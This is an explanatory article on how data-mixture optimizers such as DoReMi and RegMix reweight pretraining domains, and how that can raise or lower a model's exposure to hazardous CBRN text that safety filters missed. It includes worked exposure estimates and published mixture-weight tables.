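# Data-mixture optimization and the filtering of hazardous content from AI training data

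## How a filter and a mixture optimizer act on the same training data

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. That corpus comes mainly from the public web. Developers discard most of the web text they find and decide how often the model trains on each part of the rest.

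Developers use a hazard filter, which is a rule or classifier, to remove documents that appear to contain dangerous knowledge, especially knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Choosing the proportions of the remaining text is a separate task with a different goal. They often do this by mixture optimization, in which an algorithm searches for the proportions that score best on a stated metric.

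No filter catches everything, so the corpus that reaches the mixture optimizer still contains some hazardous documents, along with many harmless ones on related subjects such as technical biology. If more technical biology improves the metric, the optimizer may increase its share of the mixture and partly undo the filtering, even though the filter itself hasn't changed. Published experiments give mixed evidence on whether this happens.

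### From a web crawl to training data

Many developers describe their corpora in a paragraph or two. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its open models, gives far more detail, so the pipeline it describes is a good example.

The team started from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted the plain text of 252.6 billion documents. They then used simple rules to filter out spam and adult sites by web address, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and anything not in English. This removed about 85% of the documents. Next, the team removed duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of the remaining documents, and near-copies made up 23% of what was left after that. The final web corpus had 9.7 billion documents.

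Two classifiers then labelled every document. One assigned it to one of 24 topics. The other, a quality classifier, scored how useful it looked as training data. The team had trained the quality classifier to distinguish question-and-answer and chat text from ordinary web pages. They then split the documents in each topic into 20 quality tiers, which gave 480 buckets.

Mixing began only at this point. A domain is any part of the corpus that the developer treats as one unit when mixing. It can be a source (such as Wikipedia), a topic, a format, or a cluster found by an algorithm. A domain's mixture weight is the share of training tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) drawn from it, and the weights sum to one. Sampling, the final step, can shrink a domain or repeat it. Olmo 3's web pages shrank from 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.51 trillion in the training mix.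 Its mathematical web pages grew from 34 billion tokens to 152 billion, so a typical page appeared four or five times in the mix.

After the main training run, developers carry out a shorter stage called annealing (or midtraining), in which they give more weight to selected, often technical data. Olmo 3's annealing stage used 100 billion tokens.

Developers place hazard filters at different points in such a pipeline. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered late, removing text related to biological threats from a deduplicated version of the DCLM dataset. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, had built DCLM using rule-based cleaning, deduplication and a quality classifier. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), repetition came before the safety check. The source corpus already contained 2 to 7 copies of some documents, and the researchers scored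 each unique document once and copied the score to its duplicates. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) lists filtering first, followed by deduplication, source weighting and extra copies of high-value data. Some developers don't yet filter for specific dangers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

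The order of filtering, quality selection and mixing matters because an error rate measured on one collection may not hold for another. Suppose a developer runs the hazard filter, reads a random sample of the documents that passed, and finds one hazardous document in a hundred thousand. If quality selection and mixing come afterwards, hazardous documents may be several times as common in the data the model trains on. Running the filter last avoids that problem, but it does not help with repeated documents. If the filter wrongly passes a document that has seven copies, all seven end up in the training data.

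### What the optimizer looks for

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulation. Each domain i has a weight wᵢ and a text distribution Pᵢ, and training draws from the blend Σ wᵢPᵢ. Training with weights w produces a model with parameters θ(w), and the optimizer seeks the weights that minimize L(θ(w)), the model's loss on a held-out evaluation. This puts one optimization problem inside another, because judging a single set of weights means training a whole model on it.

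Doing that at full size would take too much compute, so most methods that learn the weights use a proxy model, a small model that takes little compute to train and is used to predict which data will suit a large one. Some methods, such as DoReMi, adjust the weights while the proxy trains and then use the resulting weights for the large model. Others, such as RegMix, train many proxies on different mixtures, fit a regression from weights to scores, and pick the mixture with the best predicted score. The Olmo 3 team used the regression method with about five proxies per domain, each with 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. For proxies of that size, *Olmix* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 0.9 with one-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures, so the mixtures rank in nearly the same order at both sizes.

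That objective has no term for hazards, so two mixtures with equal loss count as equally good, even if one contains ten times as much hazardous text. Chen and colleagues say that a mixture heavy in narrow or biased sources may complicate later safety tuning, but their mathematics does not account for this.

The mixture an optimizer chooses therefore depends on the evaluation, which often includes MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced this multiple-choice test, which has 57 tasks across the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences. They range from elementary level to the level of professional examinations, including the American medical licensing exams. MMLU is one of the three main metrics in DataComp-LM. Because it covers biology, chemistry and medicine, tuning a corpus to it could affect how much text on those subjects the corpus contains.

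### The filter's rule and the filter's intent

A hazard filter has a rule for which documents to remove and an intent that the trained model should lack some stated dangerous capability. People tend to use "the filter" to mean either one.

O'Brien and colleagues filter pretraining data with the intent of producing a model that durably lacks knowledge related to biological threats. Their rule sends any document with two or more terms from a blocklist to a classifier, which removes the document if its score passes a threshold. A stricter version uses the blocklist alone and removes 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Anyone can verify that the rule was followed by rerunning it, but finding out whether it achieved its purpose requires training the model and testing it.

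The rule can hold perfectly while its intent fails, in two ways. First, the filter can let through a hazardous document, which is called a miss, or false negative. Second, the filter correctly passes near-miss documents, whose subjects are close to what it removes, such as ordinary papers on virus biology. Enough of these near-miss documents might teach a model much of what the filter was meant to keep from it.

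Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, point out that even refined data selection only estimates which documents teach a subject, and remains a proxy for what the model learns. For their baseline, they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the tokens in an educational web corpus. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the rest then needed only about 100,000 tokens of further training on medical papers to predict such papers as well as a model trained on the full corpus. Some of that quick recovery probably came from picking up the style of the papers, so it doesn't show that the filtered model already knew the medicine. But 100,000 tokens is very little text, so the documents that passed the filter must have provided the groundwork.

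Weapons knowledge is awkward to measure because a public test of it would itself spread that knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by writing questions on precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and by removing sensitive and export-controlled material. The published version has 3,668 questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. It therefore covers the chemical and biological parts of CBRN, but not the radiological or nuclear parts, and adds cybersecurity, which is outside CBRN. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%.

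A low WMDP score is better evidence about misuse risk than a high one, because a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while a model that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows. WMDP tests neighbouring knowledge, so near-miss documents can raise a model's score even if the filter made no mistakes. It is hard to tell from the score whether such a rise reflects greater danger or only better knowledge of biology.

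A developer who makes an inability argument claims that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. That claim depends on the filter having achieved its purpose. A list of removed documents does not establish this, especially when the mixture weights changed after the filter ran.

### Counting hazard exposure

One can at least count the hazardous tokens that the model trains on after filtering, selection and repetition. This number is the hazard exposure, H.

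H = T · Σ wᵢ λᵢ rᵢ

Here T is the total number of training tokens and wᵢ is the mixture weight of domain i, so T·wᵢ tokens come from that domain. The miss rate rᵢ is the hazardous share of the tokens that passed the filter in domain i. The selection lift λᵢ is how many times as likely a missed hazardous document is to be selected as an average document in its domain. If selection within the domain is random, λᵢ is 1. If documents repeat, λᵢ is a ratio of numbers of copies instead. The sum runs over all domains, and for a model with an annealing stage, one computes H for each stage and adds the results.

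The miss rate is the share of all documents in a domain that are hazardous and get past the filter. It is easily confused with the filter's false-negative rate, which is the share of hazardous documents that get past. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* at 98% recall and 44% precision, meaning that it catches 98 of every 100 hazardous documents but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Suppose a filter with that recall is applied to two domains with invented contents. If one in 20,000 general web documents is hazardous, about one in a million is both hazardous and missed. If one in 200 science documents is hazardous, about one in 10,000 is both hazardous and missed. The false-negative rate is 2% in both domains, but the miss rate is a hundred times higher for the science text because hazardous documents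 are a hundred times more common there.

Suppose the two invented domains are used in a training run of one trillion tokens, and all documents are the same length. General web text starts with a weight of 0.95 and science text with 0.05. An optimizer then raises the science weight to 0.20. Finally, a quality classifier makes science documents that the filter missed twice as likely to be selected as average ones.

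| Invented case | Hazardous tokens from web text | Hazardous tokens from science text | Total | Relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science at 0.05 | 0.95 million | 5 million | 5.95 million | 1 |
| Science at 0.20 | 0.80 million | 20 million | 20.8 million | about 3.5 |
| Science at 0.20, lift of 2 | 0.80 million | 40 million | 40.8 million | about 6.9 |

The filter stayed the same from the first row to the last, but exposure grew nearly sevenfold, and almost all of it came from a domain that began as 5% of the training data. An audit of the whole corpus would have been a poor guide to this exposure, since 95 of every 100 tokens sampled would have come from the other domain, which contributed little of it.

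The increase from the first row to the second comes only from weight, because the optimizer moved training toward a domain with many missed documents. Selection within the domain accounts for the rest. A lift of 2 is modest, since a classifier that keeps only the best-scoring tenth of a domain could produce a lift of up to 10 if every missed document scored in that tenth. The lift could also be near zero if the missed documents were rambling and badly written, because they would score low and quality selection would remove some of what the filter missed. Missed documents that read like textbooks or journal articles are more worrying because they would tend to score high.

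Repetition is harder to spot, because H counts a token every time the model trains on it. Suppose the invented science domain holds only 50 billion tokens. The model trains on the whole domain once at a weight of 0.05 and four times at 0.20, so the additional 15 million hazardous tokens are the same 5 million repeated three more times. Some documents can also be repeated more than others. In an example in *Olmo 3*, the sampling curve drops the lowest 40% of documents by quality and includes the top 5% seven times. If the average document in a domain appears twice, a hazardous document that the filter missed in that top 5% has a lift of 3.5.

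The effect of a given H on a model is much less certain than H itself. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted subject, and let varying shares of the Spanish text through the filter. Even a few missed samples sharply improved the model's Spanish, which suggests that small increases in exposure are serious.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found nearly the opposite with invented biographies mixed into web text. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% or less of the training data, but about 80% of them at 40%. Training far longer at a low share barely helped. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that a language consists of patterns that recur in every sentence, while a biography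 is a list of arbitrary facts. Weapons-relevant knowledge includes some of both, so neither result fully applies to it.

When biographies made up a low share of the mixture, models memorized more if Gu and colleagues cut the number of biographies and showed each one more often. A model may therefore learn more from seven passes over one missed document than from one pass over seven different ones, although H is the same. Larger models also start to learn at lower shares, so a small proxy can show no trace of hazardous knowledge that the full-sized model would learn from the same mixture.

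### Two opposed expectations

Optimization may well work against the filter. Developers pick metrics for the abilities they want, including science. The Olmo 3 team says it chose benchmarks to prioritize science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code, and its optimized web mixture gave science and software topics far more weight than their share of the web. Such technical text is close in subject to hazardous content, and a filter's misses are likely to be densest there. If so, optimizing for capability metrics favours text similar to what the filter removed, and wᵢ and λᵢ rise where rᵢ is high.

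An optimizer could instead cut the weight of technical biology and lower exposure to hazardous content as a side effect. An average over dozens of tasks, or a loss on general web text, depends mostly on ordinary language and common knowledge, so a specialist archive with an odd style may contribute less to it than its size suggests. There is also evidence that removing hazardous text has little effect on common metrics. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed CBRN-related documents at Anthropic and saw no significant drop on MMLU, code or prose. If removing these documents doesn't worsen the metric, an optimizer can improve it little by favouring the ones the filter missed. It might still favour related documents, because the ordinary science around the hazard helps with chemistry and biology exams, and filters are designed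 to leave most of that science in place.

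## DoReMi on the Pile: an optimizer that moved away from biomedical papers

One early optimizer, *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), did cut technical biology sharply. It used a small model's losses to learn mixture weights for the Pile, a public text collection of about 800 gigabytes split by source into 22 domains. Three of the domains are biomedical: PubMed Central (full research papers), PubMed Abstracts, and NIH ExPorter (descriptions of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health). In the main experiment, their combined weight fell from about 20% to about 2%.

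DoReMi is now mainly of historical interest. Developers such as the Olmo 3 team use the regression method instead, and several research groups have found DoReMi's weights unstable. But the paper lists the weight of every domain in the Pile, which keeps biomedical text in separate domains, so it shows how an optimizer weighted that text.

### How the algorithm sets the weights

The researchers first train a 280-million-parameter reference model in the ordinary way, using the Pile's default weights. They then train a proxy model of the same size, and this training produces the new weights. Finally, they resample the Pile with the new weights and train the 8-billion-parameter main model.

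The proxy's training follows a minimax objective:

min over θ, max over w, of Σ wᵢ eᵢ(θ), where eᵢ(θ) = (1/Nᵢ) Σ [ℓ_θ(x) − ℓ_ref(x)]

Here θ denotes the proxy's parameters, wᵢ is the weight of domain i, and Nᵢ is the number of tokens in that domain. The inner sum is over the domain's documents x, and ℓ_θ and ℓ_ref are the losses of the proxy and the reference model. The excess loss eᵢ measures how much worse the proxy predicts the domain than the reference model does. The maximization over w puts weight on the domain with the largest excess loss, and the minimization over θ trains the proxy to reduce that loss.

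A blog post also titled *DoReMi* (Xie, 2023) explains why the reference loss is needed. Some text is unpredictable however long a model trains on it, so prioritising the domains with the highest raw loss would mostly add noisy data. Excess loss is high only where the reference predicts well and the proxy does not yet, which suggests that there is more to learn. The researchers also tried each half of the difference alone, favouring either the domains hardest for the proxy or those easiest for the reference. Neither version beat the default weights on any of the 22 domains.

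Each training step of the proxy works as follows:

1. Draw a batch with equal probability from every domain, whatever its size or current weight.
2. For each token, subtract the reference loss from the proxy loss and replace negative results with zero. Average the results within each domain to get eᵢ.
3. Multiply each weight by exp(ηeᵢ), with η = 1, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. Smooth the weights by replacing wᵢ with (1 − c)wᵢ + c/22, with c = 0.001, so that no domain drops to zero.
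5. Update the proxy on the batch, scaling each domain's loss by its new weight.

After 200,000 steps, the algorithm returns the average of the domain weights over the whole run. Averaging matters because the exponential update can change the weights quickly. If two domains start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, one update changes their weights to about 0.60 and 0.40. If that gap in excess loss lasted for ten updates, the first domain would have about 55 times the weight of the second.

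Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the main 8-billion-parameter model. The main model averaged 26.6% on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, compared with 20.0% for a model trained on the default weights. It also reached the default model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. None of the five tasks is a science exam, and DoReMi sets the weights without using any benchmark.

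### What happened to the biomedical text

The researchers ran the algorithm with proxies of several sizes and published the weights from two of them.

| Domain | Default weight | 280M proxy | 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (general web) | 0.1121 | 0.6057 | 0.1199 |
| OpenWebText2 (web) | 0.1247 | 0.1019 | 0.3289 |
| PubMed Central | 0.1071 | 0.0046 | 0.0149 |
| PubMed Abstracts | 0.0845 | 0.0113 | 0.1461 |
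| NIH ExPorter | 0.0052 | 0.0063 | 0.0094 |
| ArXiv (scientific preprints) | 0.1052 | 0.0036 | 0.0384 |
| PhilPapers (philosophy) | 0.0027 | 0.0274 | 0.0063 |

With the 280-million-parameter proxy, PubMed Central lost about 96% of its weight and ArXiv about 97%, while Pile-CC's weight grew more than fivefold. This counts against the idea that optimizers generally shift training toward technical text. Some scholarly sources did gain weight, though, with PhilPapers rising tenfold and NIH ExPorter rising slightly.

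Part of the drop in PubMed Central's weight may only undo the extra weight that the Pile's creators gave academic text. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (Albalak, Pan and colleagues, 2023) points out that they relied on intuition when they made that choice. Still, PubMed Central's final weight was a tenth of the about 0.045 that each domain would get in an equal split among 22.

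DoReMi cut PubMed Central's contribution to the main model's training run from roughly 11 billion tokens to half a billion, out of about 105 billion. The model still predicted biomedical papers better, with its loss on held-out PubMed Central text falling from 1.60 to 1.46. Its loss fell on the other 21 domains too. Predicting papers well is not the same as recalling their facts, but the result makes it harder to infer lost capability from a lower weight.

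Xie and colleagues suggest an explanation based on entropy, meaning how unpredictable the next token is. A model needs few examples of very predictable text. It also gains little from text that is close to random, because an untrained model already gives every token almost the same probability. Both kinds can therefore be given less weight with little loss in performance, and the extra training on text in between may improve performance on every domain.

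They illustrate this with three artificial domains, each with its own probabilities for three tokens: (1, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A simple estimator starts from even guesses and updates them with n samples. Its expected error in a domain is

(nH + s²Δ) / (n + s)²

where H measures how unpredictable the domain is, Δ is how far the starting guess lies from the truth, and s is how strongly the estimator holds to that guess. For the random domain Δ is zero, so the error is smallest with no samples at all. For the fully predictable domain H is zero, and the error shrinks quickly as samples arrive. In a simulation, DoReMi gave the three domains weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0.

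The example shows that such a reallocation can help every domain at once, but it doesn't show that biomedical papers lost weight for this reason. Loss after training is a rough guide to entropy, and the 8-billion-parameter default model had the same loss, 1.64, on ArXiv and Pile-CC. Yet DoReMi removed nearly all of ArXiv's weight and made Pile-CC most of the mixture. Overlap between domains may matter more, since broad web text contains some science but a research archive contains little everyday language.

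### A larger proxy brought the abstracts back

With a one-billion-parameter proxy, the weight of PubMed Abstracts rose to 0.1461, well above its default and second only to OpenWebText2. The three biomedical domains together got about 17% of the mixture, a little below their original 20%. Xie and colleagues describe the two sets of weights as similar except for which web domain has the largest weight. PubMed Central and ArXiv fit that description, since both stayed far below their defaults, but PubMed Abstracts does not.

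The larger proxy, with one billion parameters, produced a worse mixture. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with its weights averaged 22.4% on the five tasks. The proxy also predicted every domain worse than an ordinary model of the same size, and the researchers suspect that their optimization method works less well at larger sizes. But 22.4% still beats the 20.0% from the default weights, so a developer who had run only the larger proxy could reasonably have accepted its weights. The size of the proxy, a choice unrelated to biology, determined whether DoReMi removed nine-tenths of the biomedical share or about an eighth of it.

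DoReMi's weights can vary with the number of training steps as well as with proxy size. In *DoGE*, Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023) ran DoReMi on a corpus with seven domains, first for 10,000 steps and then for 50,000. The resulting weights differed by 0.08 on average, more than half the average domain weight.

The tokenizer also seems to matter. Albalak and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on the Pile with a tokenizer of about 50,000 tokens, whereas DoReMi's published weights came from one with 256,000. The published weights made average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 0.7% worse than the Pile's default weights did, while weights recomputed with the smaller tokenizer made it 2.6% better. DoReMi's reported improvement on every domain may therefore not carry over to other setups, and its biomedical weights may not either.

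### The methods that followed

Albalak and colleagues proposed an alternative that adjusts the mixture during the main training run and needs no proxy model. It treats each domain as an arm of a slot machine whose reward is the model's current loss there, so domains that the model predicts badly get more weight. PubMed Central, ArXiv and GitHub lost the most weight relative to the Pile's defaults. This is consistent with DoReMi's result, but it may partly reflect the mixture's move toward equal shares, since PubMed Central and ArXiv began with two of the largest. The method raised MMLU accuracy from 27.5% to 28.4%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence about exam knowledge either way.

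DoGE raises a domain's weight when a training step on that domain would also reduce the loss on a chosen target. It estimates this from how well the two gradients align. The target can be text outside the training corpus, and Fan and colleagues give science as an example of a field whose own datasets may be too small to matter in pretraining. DoReMi can't optimize for an outside target because it only compares losses on the domains it trains on. If a developer chose a scientific target, DoGE would probably give more weight to related technical text, including near-miss documents.

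*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DoReMi's weights swing sharply from step to step, and proposes a method that still learns the weights during training but is meant to steady them. The method models the weights as draws from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that sum to one. A small network predicts the distribution's parameters from the current domain losses, and training adjusts the network to improve the model's loss on a validation set. The final mixture is the distribution's average, so a single noisy batch has less effect.

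On 17 domains of the Pile, this method gave Pile-CC a weight of 0.59 and Wikipedia 0.31, leaving about 0.10 for the other 15 domains, including all the biomedical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture averaged 48.5% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for DoReMi's weights and 48.2% for RegMix's. The search used about 1/87 of DoReMi's compute.

The low biomedical share is limited evidence about the value of biomedical papers, because the validation set came from Pile-CC and so favored web text. The benchmarks also required little specialist training material. Yuan and colleagues' Pile-CC baseline, apparently a model trained on that domain alone, averaged 47.8%. Even on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, it scored 80.6%, compared with 80.8% for the model trained with DoReMi's weights.

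Other successors have moved further from DoReMi's approach. Domain2Vec, one of those Chen and colleagues list, represents datasets as vectors to find a mixture without training on candidate mixtures.

### Less exposure, and more of it from the web

Applying the exposure formula to the two web domains and three biomedical domains illustrates how the two published mixtures could change a model's exposure to hazardous text. The miss rates are the ones invented earlier, one hazardous token in a million for web text and one in 10,000 for science text. In a run of one trillion tokens, the default weights would expose the model to about 19.9 million hazardous tokens from these five domains. The weights from the smaller proxy would cut that to 2.9 million, but those from the larger proxy would cut it only to 17.5 million.

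The smaller proxy's mixture also changes where a developer should look for hazardous text that the filter missed. Web text supplies about 1% of the hazardous tokens under the default weights and about 24% under the new ones. DoReMi sets one weight for all of Pile-CC and samples at random within it, so any page on technical biology there appears more than five times as often. If the filter's miss rate on web text were more than about 37% of its miss rate on biomedical papers, total exposure from these domains would rise despite the cut to biomedical papers.

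Xie and colleagues did not test DoReMi on a corpus that had passed through a hazard filter, so its behavior on one can only be inferred from the algorithm. If a filter removes a fifth of a biology domain before either small model trains, the removed documents add nothing to either model's loss, and the update rule does not directly compensate for their absence. But if the domain keeps its weight, each surviving document appears 1.25 times as often, including hazardous documents the filter missed and near-miss documents.

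The same thing would happen if a developer applied DoReMi's published weights to a filtered copy of the Pile. Reusing the weights is a realistic shortcut, because Hugging Face's *Models Trained with DoReMi Data Mixture* describes a one-billion-parameter model trained with the weights unchanged, including 0.0046 for PubMed Central.

Recomputing the weights after filtering could raise or lower the domain's share. Both small models would have less related text to learn from, so both would probably predict the near-miss documents worse, and the difference between their losses could grow or shrink. The documents the filter missed would barely change the domain's average excess loss. If they made up one token in 10,000, even a large excess loss of 3 on each would add only 0.0003.

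The greater danger comes from a reference model trained before the filter existed, which a developer might reuse to save compute. That model would predict text on the filtered subject much better than a new proxy trained on filtered data. DoReMi would treat the gap as room for the proxy to improve and raise the domain's weight. Such a gap can track hazardous content closely enough that Anthropic's CBRN researchers tried using the difference between two models' losses to detect it. Training a new reference model on the filtered corpus would remove this particular reason for raising the weight.

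Smaller domains would make the problem worse. Xie and colleagues suggest using clustering to find finer domains, or reweighting individual documents, and warn that their worst-case objective could then put all the weight on a few examples. Hazardous documents make up too little of a domain as large as PubMed Central to determine its weight. They might make up enough of a small cluster of closely related papers to do so, and with an unfiltered reference model that cluster could have the highest excess loss in the corpus.

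## RegMix aimed at web text and at exam questions

Unlike DoReMi, RegMix (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lets developers optimize a mixture for anything they can measure on a small model, such as loss on web pages or on the answers to exam questions. When optimized for web text, it reduced the weight of biomedical papers about as much as DoReMi had. A later team used it to optimize for an exam, which raised the weight of science pages more than sixfold.

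### How the regression works

RegMix has four steps:

1. Draw several hundred random mixtures and train a tiny model on each.
2. Measure the target metric on every tiny model, and fit a regression that predicts the metric from the mixture weights.
3. Use the regression to score a very large number of new random mixtures, and average the hundred best.
4. Train the large model on that average.

The random mixtures come from a Dirichlet distribution based on each domain's share of the tokens. Liu and colleagues multiply those shares by a factor between 0.1 and 5 before sampling. Small factors give lopsided mixtures in which one or two domains get nearly all the weight, and large factors give more even ones. The regression has to be fitted to both kinds. A domain with few tokens rarely gets a high weight, which is sensible because a large training run would soon use up its tokens.

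The simplest regression is linear and predicts the metric as y = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + … + ωₙxₙ, where xᵢ is the weight of domain i and ωᵢ is its effect. This assumes that each extra percentage point of a domain helps or hurts by the same amount, whatever else is in the mixture. The researchers got better predictions from LightGBM, a program that adds up many small decision trees and so can represent a domain that helps only up to a point or only when combined with another. The fitted model scored a million mixtures in less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor.

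The method assumes that data mixtures rank in the same order by loss for tiny and large models, even though the tiny models' losses are far worse. Liu and colleagues call this rank invariance. To test it on 17 domains of the Pile, they trained 512 models with one million parameters each on one billion tokens, with loss on held-out Pile-CC text (the Pile's general web pages) as the target. Training all 512 took about 2% of the compute used for a single one-billion-parameter model. They then trained 64 one-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens each, using mixtures that had not been used to fit the regression. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order was 97% for LightGBM and 88% for linear regression.

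For the same compute, training 512 small models on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than training 128 on 0.8 billion each.

### Aimed at web text

The choice of Pile-CC as the target is supported by tests on 64 larger models, in which loss on Pile-CC tracked benchmark scores more closely than loss on any other domain did. Many researchers would have picked Wikipedia, and Liu and colleagues had expected it to be the better choice too. The correlation was close to 1 for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Most of the benchmarks test common sense and reading. The researchers left out MMLU because models of this size score near chance on it, so their finding that web text helps most doesn't extend to specialist knowledge.

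RegMix's learned weights appear below next to the Pile's defaults and DoReMi's weights. Liu and colleagues rescaled the older weights to fit the 17 domains, which raised them. For example, DoReMi's weight for Pile-CC was 0.606 on the full Pile, before rescaling.

| Domain | Pile default | DoReMi | RegMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (general web) | 0.142 | 0.743 | 0.870 |
| Wikipedia | 0.117 | 0.086 | 0.016 |
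| ArXiv | 0.134 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| PubMed Central | 0.136 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| PubMed Abstracts | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| NIH ExPorter | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

When RegMix is aimed at web text, the three biomedical domains fall from 25% of the mixture to 2.8%, the same total as under DoReMi's weights. The two algorithms are quite different, but their agreement is less impressive than it looks because web pages are, unsurprisingly, the best text for learning to predict web pages. PubMed Abstracts still has the third-largest weight, behind Pile-CC and a set of chat logs, which is slightly odd. However, that weight is 2.4% and may be little more than an artifact of averaging a hundred random mixtures.

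A one-billion-parameter model trained on the RegMix mixture averaged 47.3% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 46.8% for DoReMi's weights and 45.1% for the default weights. RegMix's search used about a tenth of DoReMi's compute. A model trained on Pile-CC alone also averaged 46.8%, without any search.

In a second round of tests, which did include MMLU, the default mixture scored 28.6% and the RegMix mixture 28.7%. Both scores are too close to chance to show whether the missing biomedical text reduced the model's exam knowledge.

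### Aimed at an exam

The Pile is already divided by source, but most newer corpora are a single huge web crawl without domain labels, so an optimizer has no domains to reweight. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) first created labels and then applied RegMix to the resulting domains. Their tool, WebOrganizer, assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. Formats describe a page's style and purpose, and include tutorials, product pages and academic writing.

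They had a large language model label a sample of pages and trained two classifiers of 140 million parameters to imitate it. The topic classifier matched the large model on 93.5% of the pages where the large model was confident. They then used the classifiers to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens. Technical biology is spread over more than one topic. Biology and biotechnology fall under Science & Technology, along with physics, chemistry, mathematics and engineering, while medicine and veterinary science fall under Health.

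Wettig and colleagues trained 512 models for topics and another 512 for formats, each with 50 million parameters and one billion training tokens. They measured loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions instead of on web text, and gave each model five solved examples before each question. They did this for MMLU, for HellaSwag, and for the average of the two. They capped each domain at 6.5 times its share of the corpus so that they could draw 30 billion training tokens from the 200 billion without repeating any. They also applied a small penalty to mixtures far from the corpus's own.

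These are the topic shares in percent, with the corpus as it stood and the three mixtures that RegMix predicted:

| Topic | Corpus | For MMLU | For HellaSwag | For both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Finance & Business | 7.5 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3 | 0.1 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.0 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
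| Home & Hobbies | 5.9 | 1.1 | 16.5 | 10.9 |
| Education & Jobs | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Literature | 4.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Social Life | 4.8 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Religion | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 |
| Food & Dining | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Travel | 3.3 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Crime & Law | 3.1 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Games | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
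| Transportation | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Software | 2.7 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Art & Design | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Fashion & Beauty | 2.4 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| History | 2.3 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Software Development | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Hardware | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Industrial | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Adult | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

When RegMix targeted MMLU, it increased the weight of Science & Technology 6.4-fold, almost to the cap, so the weight might have gone higher without one. It also tripled the weight of History and more than doubled that of Health. When it targeted HellaSwag on the same corpus, it cut the weight of science nearly in half and shifted weight to hobbies, sports and fashion.

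The last column is the most useful one for a developer, since few people tune a corpus to a single test. Adding a commonsense test hardly lowered the share of science, which stayed at 25.5%. RegMix kept the science that MMLU favours and some of the hobbies that HellaSwag favours, and cut the share of almost everything else. Health, however, fell back to about its share of the corpus.

The formats moved in a similar way. These are the ones that matter most here:

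| Format | Corpus | For MMLU | For HellaSwag | For both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Blog | 22.9 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 19.7 |
| Product Page | 11.5 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| News Article | 9.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| Academic Writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| Q&A Forum | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

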